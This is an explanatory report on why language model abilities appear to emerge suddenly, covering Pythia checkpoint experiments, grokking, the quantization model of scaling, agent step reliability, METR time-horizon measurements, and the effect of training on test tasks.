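Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same kind of change behind other abilities. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Every run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. An ability counted as having emerged in a run if the final checkpoint gave that token the highest probability. The point of emergence was the earliest training step at which this happened. Because the models did not seem to lose an ability once they had it, the team could search for this step by binary search, testing a checkpoint halfway through the remaining range and discarding the half that could not contain the change. They used the midpoint between the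 first successful checkpoint and the one before it as their estimate.

One prompt repeated a string of numbers and stopped before the last one. All ten runs with 160 million parameters learned to supply the missing number, as did all ten with 410 million, but some runs of smaller models never did. The point of emergence varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. The other tests were to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people, John or Mary, was the recipient in a sentence. In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This probability is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring cannot have caused the jump.

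Next, the team tested whether attention patterns were responsible. They ran a prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded every head's pattern. Then they ran it through the previous checkpoint, which still failed, and replaced one head's pattern at a time with the later one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After excluding heads that only shifted attention onto the first token of the prompt, they selected the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. With all 16 later patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint closed most of the gap with the later one. On the number string, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that found the number to copy, much as in an induction head.

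So the earlier model lacked the right attention patterns, which are spread over several heads, but the rest of the model could already use them. Fewer than 16 heads had a smaller effect.

The jump was abrupt relative to the whole training run, but it could have been gradual between the two checkpoints. Pythia's developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, so the 1,000 steps between checkpoints cover about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the run.

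Performance on different prompts of the same type also jumped at different times, even within one model. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the prompts only partly shared a mechanism.

### Why attention patterns can be hard to learn

No single correct attention pattern exists for ordinary text. To study the difficulty directly, Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known one, the linear map. The model receives a random string of S bits and must produce S more. Each new bit depends on s of the original bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. In matrix form,

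x′ = A × x mod 2

where x is the original string, x′ is the new one, and A is a grid of zeros and ones with s ones in every row. The team mostly used S = 16 and s = 3. A model must therefore discover which three of the 16 original bits determine each new bit. There are 560 possible trios per row. Finding two of the three bits does not help, because the third reverses the answer half the time. Partial progress on the pattern thus brings almost no improvement in predictions.

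As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task, its total loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. The losses on individual output bits showed that a drop occurred when the model learned one row of A. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the bits in the row being learned. With other seeds, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

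When the team added a bonus to the attention weights on the correct bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With s = 8, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it finished learning in under 1,000. The final arithmetic was easy once the model attended to the correct bits.

String length also mattered. The models could learn any version of the task with 8 bits, but with 32 they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. In another task, each cell in a row changed according to its immediate neighbours, so the attention pattern stayed simple at any length. But longer rows still produced longer plateaus, and at 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

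Having more attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. That would explain why larger models acquire an ability sooner and more reliably, even though there is no fixed minimum size for acquiring it.

### Gradual change behind a sudden result

A sudden jump in performance can also have a gradual cause inside the model. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers could memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to solve examples they had never seen. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing.

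The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 112, like hours on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was adding numbers by rotation. It represented each number a as an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Using standard trigonometric identities, it combined the angles of the two inputs and gave each candidate answer c a score of

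cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is largest when c is the correct sum. The network computed it for five values of k and added the results, so the waves reinforced each other at the right answer and largely cancelled elsewhere. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

Because the team knew the algorithm, they could track its development. They measured the loss with only the five important frequencies kept, and again with those frequencies removed. Both losses changed steadily well before the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the general method alongside them. The jump came in the final phase, when weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters during training, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains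 that the memorised answers act as noise, which drowns out the general method until the two are of comparable strength.

A continuous metric would not have revealed this progress, because the loss on unseen pairs also fell abruptly. The two hidden measures worked only because researchers understood the network's algorithm, which can be hard to work out even for a slightly different task. For years, networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the pattern becomes simple under a frequency analysis suited to multiplication, which shows that the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

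Grokking may not be a good model for pretraining. It depends on repeated passes over a small dataset, whereas 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once. Baherwani and colleagues also distinguish grokking from the jumps in Pythia, which they describe as sudden drops in training loss. In grokking, the training loss is already low when performance on new examples jumps. However, Berti and colleagues describe a proposal that emergent abilities come from a competition between memorisation and general methods, similar to the one in grokking. Reinforcement learning can also produce jumps that resemble grokking, as a later section describes.

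### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

A model's total loss usually falls without the visible steps that abrupt gains in ability might be expected to cause, apart from a small bump when induction heads form. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that jumps are frequent but that averaging hides them. If many examples each have a sharp drop in loss at a different time, the average falls smoothly.

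Looking at examples separately is only a partial solution, because one example may depend on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split up the change in each example's loss. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension per parameter. Their method, POLCA, picks out important directions in this space and estimates how much of the change came from movement along each. A direction's contribution is roughly the slope of the loss along it multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. POLCA then groups examples whose loss along a direction dropped at the same time.

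The researchers tested POLCA on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position in the answer. POLCA also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves did not show. The researchers also report interpretable groups in English text.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show mathematically how such jumps could produce the scaling laws. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law,

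p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that the average loss on the relevant predictions is b before the model learns a quantum and a afterwards. If each prediction depends on one quantum, a model that has learned the first n of them has an expected loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need something the model has not learned. For large n, this share is approximately proportional to n^−α, so the loss above a follows a power law. With α = 1, learning 10 quanta leaves about 5.8% of predictions uncovered, and learning 100 leaves about 0.6%. Learning each new quantum produces a jump, but later quanta affect so few predictions that the total loss looks smooth.

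To connect this to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters can then hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and the loss above a falls as N^−α. For data, they assume that a model needs to see τ examples that use a quantum before it can learn it. Quantum k therefore appears once the number of training examples reaches

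D = τ / p_k

Suppose a skill matters in one example per million and takes 100 relevant examples to learn. The model would learn it after 100 million examples, or after 10 million if relevant examples were ten times as common. So a jump inside the network may be real and still depend on a developer's choice of data, as it did when Zhao and colleagues varied the share of MMLU questions.

The model also explains why some benchmark scores rise smoothly and others jump. If a benchmark needs skills of very different frequencies, language models acquire them one after another and the score rises gradually. If it depends on a single skill, or on several with similar frequencies, the score jumps.

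Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, each like one row of the linear map, with some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly while the average loss followed a power law, which confirmed that the mechanism can work.

The evidence from language is less clear. In Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Most tokens may depend on several quanta, or much of what models learn may not be discrete at all. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also tried to find quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's parameters would need to change to predict each one better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The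 theory predicted −1.08, and the difference is within the measurement's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar scaling laws from a model in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so the smooth loss curve alone cannot show that learning is abrupt. Michaud and colleagues had pointed out that the sharp drops on some tokens might be noise, and that training several seeds per size would help to settle this. Baherwani and colleagues have since partly settled it using ten seeds. For the abilities they tested, individual runs do change abruptly, but at times that vary with the seed.

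### From small models to frontier models

The best evidence about causes comes from the smallest networks. Nanda and colleagues could describe their network's algorithm almost completely because the network had one layer and one task. Baherwani and colleagues could alter attention patterns in real language models, but the models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were elementary. Du and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters and found thresholds on difficult exams, but did not look for a mechanism. Nobody has yet traced the appearance of a complex ability, such as finding a bug in a large program, to particular changes inside a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they work may widen as models grow.

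Some of these findings probably carry over to frontier models, which are mostly transformers too. Induction heads formed in all of Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer. The role of chance is harder to judge. At 160 million parameters, all ten Pythia runs had learned to repeat a string, so chance should hardly affect such basic skills in a model thousands of times larger. It could still affect abilities that a frontier model can only just learn, but testing this would mean repeating very expensive training runs.

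A broad ability probably also depends on many smaller skills. If a model learns these at different times, its progress should look gradual even if each step is abrupt inside the network. A large jump on a broad benchmark would then require the model to learn many skills at about the same time, or to learn one missing skill that had kept the others from raising its score. Comparing two released models cannot distinguish these cases, but a developer with checkpoints from a single training run could do so much more easily.

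## Why do tool use and long tasks seem to arrive all at once?

Tool use and long tasks often allow no partial credit, so steady gains in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser and reacting to their results. For each call, it must choose the right tool, supply the right inputs, format the request correctly and interpret the result. If a task takes ten calls, the agent has 40 chances to fail. With 90% reliability on each, it finishes the task about 1.5% of the time. With 95% reliability on each, it finishes 13% of the time, and with 99%, it finishes 67%.

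### From step reliability to task length

If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t, just as exact match falls with the length of an answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be if the model is to finish it with probability s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

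H = ln s / ln p

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task.

| Probability that a step succeeds | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length H that a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, where models would already seem close to the maximum score. But the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% when p is 0.95 to 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999.

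Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in per-step accuracy shrink. Doubling the length from 69 steps requires an improvement of about half a percentage point, and the next doubling requires a quarter of a point.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to working time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a human would need for the task. With h as the length of task that the agent finishes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

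2^(−t/h)

which is the formula for radioactive decay. The model makes a prediction that others can check. An agent should finish 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as the ones it finishes half the time, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

### When errors spread and when agents repair them

To test whether step reliability stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds that number to a running total. The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

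All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that soon if it got only about 95% of steps right. Qwen3 started out more accurate than that, so it became less reliable as the task went on.

Accuracy fell partly because the text grew longer and partly because of an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. They replaced the models' past answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but a history with errors still made them less accurate. This may be because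 pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason this way were equally accurate whether their previous answers were all wrong or all correct. The training may have made them focus on getting the task right instead of continuing the text. But the experiment also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have contributed, since deleting the history also helped models without this training. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

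An agent that repairs its mistakes can do much longer tasks without making fewer of them. If it catches and fixes a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − c), and the number of steps it finishes half the time becomes roughly

0.69 / ((1 − p) × (1 − c))

With p = 0.95 and no repairs, the agent manages 14 steps. It manages 27 if it catches half of its errors, about 140 if it catches nine in ten, and about 1,400 if it catches 99 in 100. The gains from making fewer errors and catching more of them multiply, so an agent that halves both its error rate and the share of errors it misses can manage tasks four times as long. The formula somewhat overstates what agents can do, since repairs take extra steps and some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. Still, it gives a reason to expect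 fast gains once models learn to check their work.

### How METR measures time horizons

There is no clear way to count the steps in real work such as fixing a bug, so researchers need another measure of a task's length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability.

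METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

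success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human professionals, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals started without any knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in that time. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for two hours.

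A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the half-life model, failure happens by chance and can occur at any minute, but for most of these tasks the outcome depended on the task. Many failures at this length may therefore come from a missing skill rather than accumulated slips.

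### From five hours to a work week

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, whereas Ord's model would have predicted roughly 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes the 80% horizon as about the same as that of older models.

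Some of that mismatch may come from the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) explains that failures on very easy tasks make the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable fits cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of about 3.1 hours and an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes, close to the ratio that a constant failure rate implies. So the data do not clearly rule out the half-life model, though they show how much the 80% horizon depends on the choice of curve.

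Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and concluded by March that this was much too low. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12 hours literally, because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and people had often guessed how long a human would need for them. The raw results are easier to interpret. Of 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

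The apparent jump from five to 12 hours might not be real. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), horizons had been doubling about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, without any very large jumps. At the 2025 rate, two and a half months would have taken the horizon from five hours to a little over seven, well inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

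METR has tried to narrow these intervals by adding tasks. In January 2026, it announced that it had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Even with these additions, it was warning by May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used still longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

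A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that pace, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.8 hours would reach 48 hours in November 2026, roughly the work week in the update. Steady growth is therefore enough to get from an afternoon's work to a week's within a year, without any sudden jump.

For very long tasks, the measure may stop making sense. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, whereas a month-long project splits fairly naturally into parts. If very long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. That would be an extreme case of a threshold in the task. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But agents had already done some very precisely specified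 jobs that would take people weeks or months, including writing a C compiler.

### How well the measurements hold up

METR's graph puts horizons on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that these steps are equally hard. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to advance quickly through the short tasks and then slow down.

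The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in its horizon estimates. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because tasks that some professionals fail take longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its professionals had to get to know each task first.

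The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the error varied with task length, which could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

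### Assigned work and judgment

A harsher criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimates horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Naam estimates the frontier horizon as of September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

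These ratios depend heavily on the 80% level. Critics cited by Naam object that some assigned tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The gap is smaller at 50%. Naam's figures for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks, so the gap is probably ten to twenty times. Performance also varies a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

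METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If internal work were simply harder by a fixed factor, its horizon would double as quickly as METR's. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it bears directly on whether the trend holds for ordinary work.

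Kinniment and colleagues' update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with clearly below it a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with none of the designs being useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

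Error correction may explain part of the difference. When a test suite fails, an agent gets a signal that something is wrong and can try again. It gets no such signal when it designs a dull experiment, so it probably catches a smaller share of those errors. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, so models have had more practice on tasks of that kind.

### Right by default

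Users face a threshold of their own. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent costs 20 minutes for writing instructions and checking the result, and if the agent fails, the user loses another 40 minutes working out what went wrong and then spends the hour anyway. With a success rate of q, the expected time is

20 + (1 − q) × 100 minutes

which is less than an hour only if q is above 60%. If the task has 50 steps and the agent gets 98% of steps right, it succeeds 36% of the time and costs the user 24 minutes on average. At 99% the user breaks even, and at 99.5% the agent saves about 18 minutes. A modest gain in reliability turns a tool that wastes time into one worth using every day.

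The software developer Simon Willison describes crossing such a threshold in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Willison found that Opus 4.5 was the first model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that usually got things right by default. Before that, the agent needed correcting so often that using it wasn't clearly faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on its coding agent in the same month. Many programmers then experimented with the tools over the December holidays and were ready to use them at work in January, so the apparent jump partly reflected when people had time to try them.

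Willison's next inflection point came in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5. It stood out because a user could state a goal, supply the necessary tools and leave the model to solve the problem by brute force. Asked to fix a display fault in the Safari browser, Fable 5 built its own way of taking screenshots and a small server to collect error messages, so that it could check whether a repair had worked. Willison puts Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same class.

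The last of the three came in September and October, in 3D modelling and game design. The games Willison had made with earlier models were dull, but the one he made with Opus 5.5 was deeply entertaining.

The same models' gains look less sudden when measured. Fable 5 is the general release of Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards against misuse. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". The tasks were too easy to measure the full extent of the model's abilities, so the gain may have been larger.

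A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided pass-or-fail scoring. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That gain is substantial, but it seems smaller than Willison's account of a new class of model would suggest. However, the pilot covered only one task, and people were already doing well on it with the older model.

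An evaluation can also find a substantial gain when a user is unsure how large the improvement is. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Willison gets a great deal done with the closely related Fable 5.2 but has not decided whether it is another inflection point or an incremental improvement. A user who can already delegate most daily work may have few tasks left that only the newer model can do.

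Opus 4.5 is the most puzzling case, because Willison noticed that it was more reliable, yet its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. The shallow curve may partly explain this. Willison also chose the tasks, knew the code and could steer the agent, whereas METR's agents worked alone on unfamiliar problems.

### Tools and token budgets

The same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on its tools and token budget. Some tools make a task possible. Willison gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, which made it possible to locate a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. Even a perfectly reliable model could not have done this without the microphones. Other tools replace an error-prone step with a dependable one, as when an agent runs a program to do a calculation. Testing tools let the agent catch a larger share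 of its errors.

Tokens matter because models do part of their work by writing it down. Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of numbers to look up and add in a single turn, and measured the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Having a model answer several times and taking the majority vote helped only slightly, so the length of the reasoning mattered, not just the total number of tokens.

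Repeated attempts are more useful when a test can pick out the correct one. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent. Repetition would have helped GPT-5 on the one-third of tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, but hardly on those it always failed.

A token limit can also create a threshold. If a task needs more tokens than the limit allows, the agent fails however good it is, so raising the limit can look like a new ability. METR therefore checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. Beforehand, it tries different software for connecting the model to its tools. Users' budgets vary much more. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Willison's entertaining game was also partly the result of a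 generous budget, since Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it after an explicit request to make it a lot more fun.

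## How much of an apparent jump comes from training on the tested task?

A better tool or a larger token budget can raise a score without changing the model, whereas training on the tested task changes the model but may improve little beyond that task. If a new model scores 20 points higher on a mathematics exam, the score alone does not show whether the model saw the questions during training, was trained on similar exams, or became better at reasoning in general.

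### Leaks, practice and general improvement

Leakage, or contamination, means the training data contained test questions or close copies of them, so the model can recite the answers. Developers try to screen for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

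Such a screen can miss training on the same kind of task if the questions differ. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) trained a chess model on puzzles from an online database and held back 1,000 puzzles from each of 74 themes for testing. The model therefore practised every theme in the test without seeing any of the test puzzles.

A model that has improved generally should also do better on tests that nobody prepared it for, but general improvement is hard to isolate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that existing methods for extracting underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores often measure the model's size instead.

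### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much training on the tested task contributes to apparent jumps. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then technical reports began to mention practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Meta used benchmark results to help choose Llama 3's data mixture.

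To compare models of different sizes, the team fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of pretraining computation, and c is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores start to rise. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

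That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from this training, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. The MMLU training consisted of three passes through 30 million tokens, which is only about 0.03% of the amount of text used to pretrain a Pythia model.

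The team also created the gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the tested tasks. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on those tasks cut the lead to 0.6 points.

Leaked questions probably do not explain the original gap. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use cloze scoring, which leaves the options out of the prompt and takes the one the model rates as the most probable continuation as its answer. Under cloze scoring, newer and older models were within about a point of each other. When the team listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats. On MMLU itself, switching to cloze scoring cut the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8, so the newer models were better at multiple-choice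 tests but did not seem to know more.

Equal scores after equal practice show that a little training can reproduce the newer models' lead, but that does not make the lead worthless. On MMLU it was mostly test technique, but a model that learns from practice problems to solve new word problems has gained a useful skill. The evidence about what developers did is indirect, since few publish their pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable practice data may be expensive or unavailable to outsiders.

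### A threshold that moves with practice

Practice also changed where the jump in MMLU scores occurred. The team tested the older models at several points during their practice and refitted the curves each time:

| Practice questions | Operations at which scores leave chance level | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
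| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The straight line relates accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining computation. After practice on 64,000 questions, the threshold fell about 23-fold, from the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score had not removed the jump, so here the training data explains more of the jump than the metric does. A likely reason is that small models strongly tend to choose option A, which hides whatever they know about the question.

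The share of relevant data in the training mix can also have a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, a continuous metric. A developer who slightly increases the share of some kind of data could therefore see an abrupt gain with no change in model size.

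### Examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) attributed many emergent abilities to in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks and separated the effects of worked examples in the prompt from those of instruction tuning, which is training on written instructions. Without worked examples, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two relied on memory of facts about Hindu mythology, and the other relied on grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves performance in general but does not produce real reasoning.

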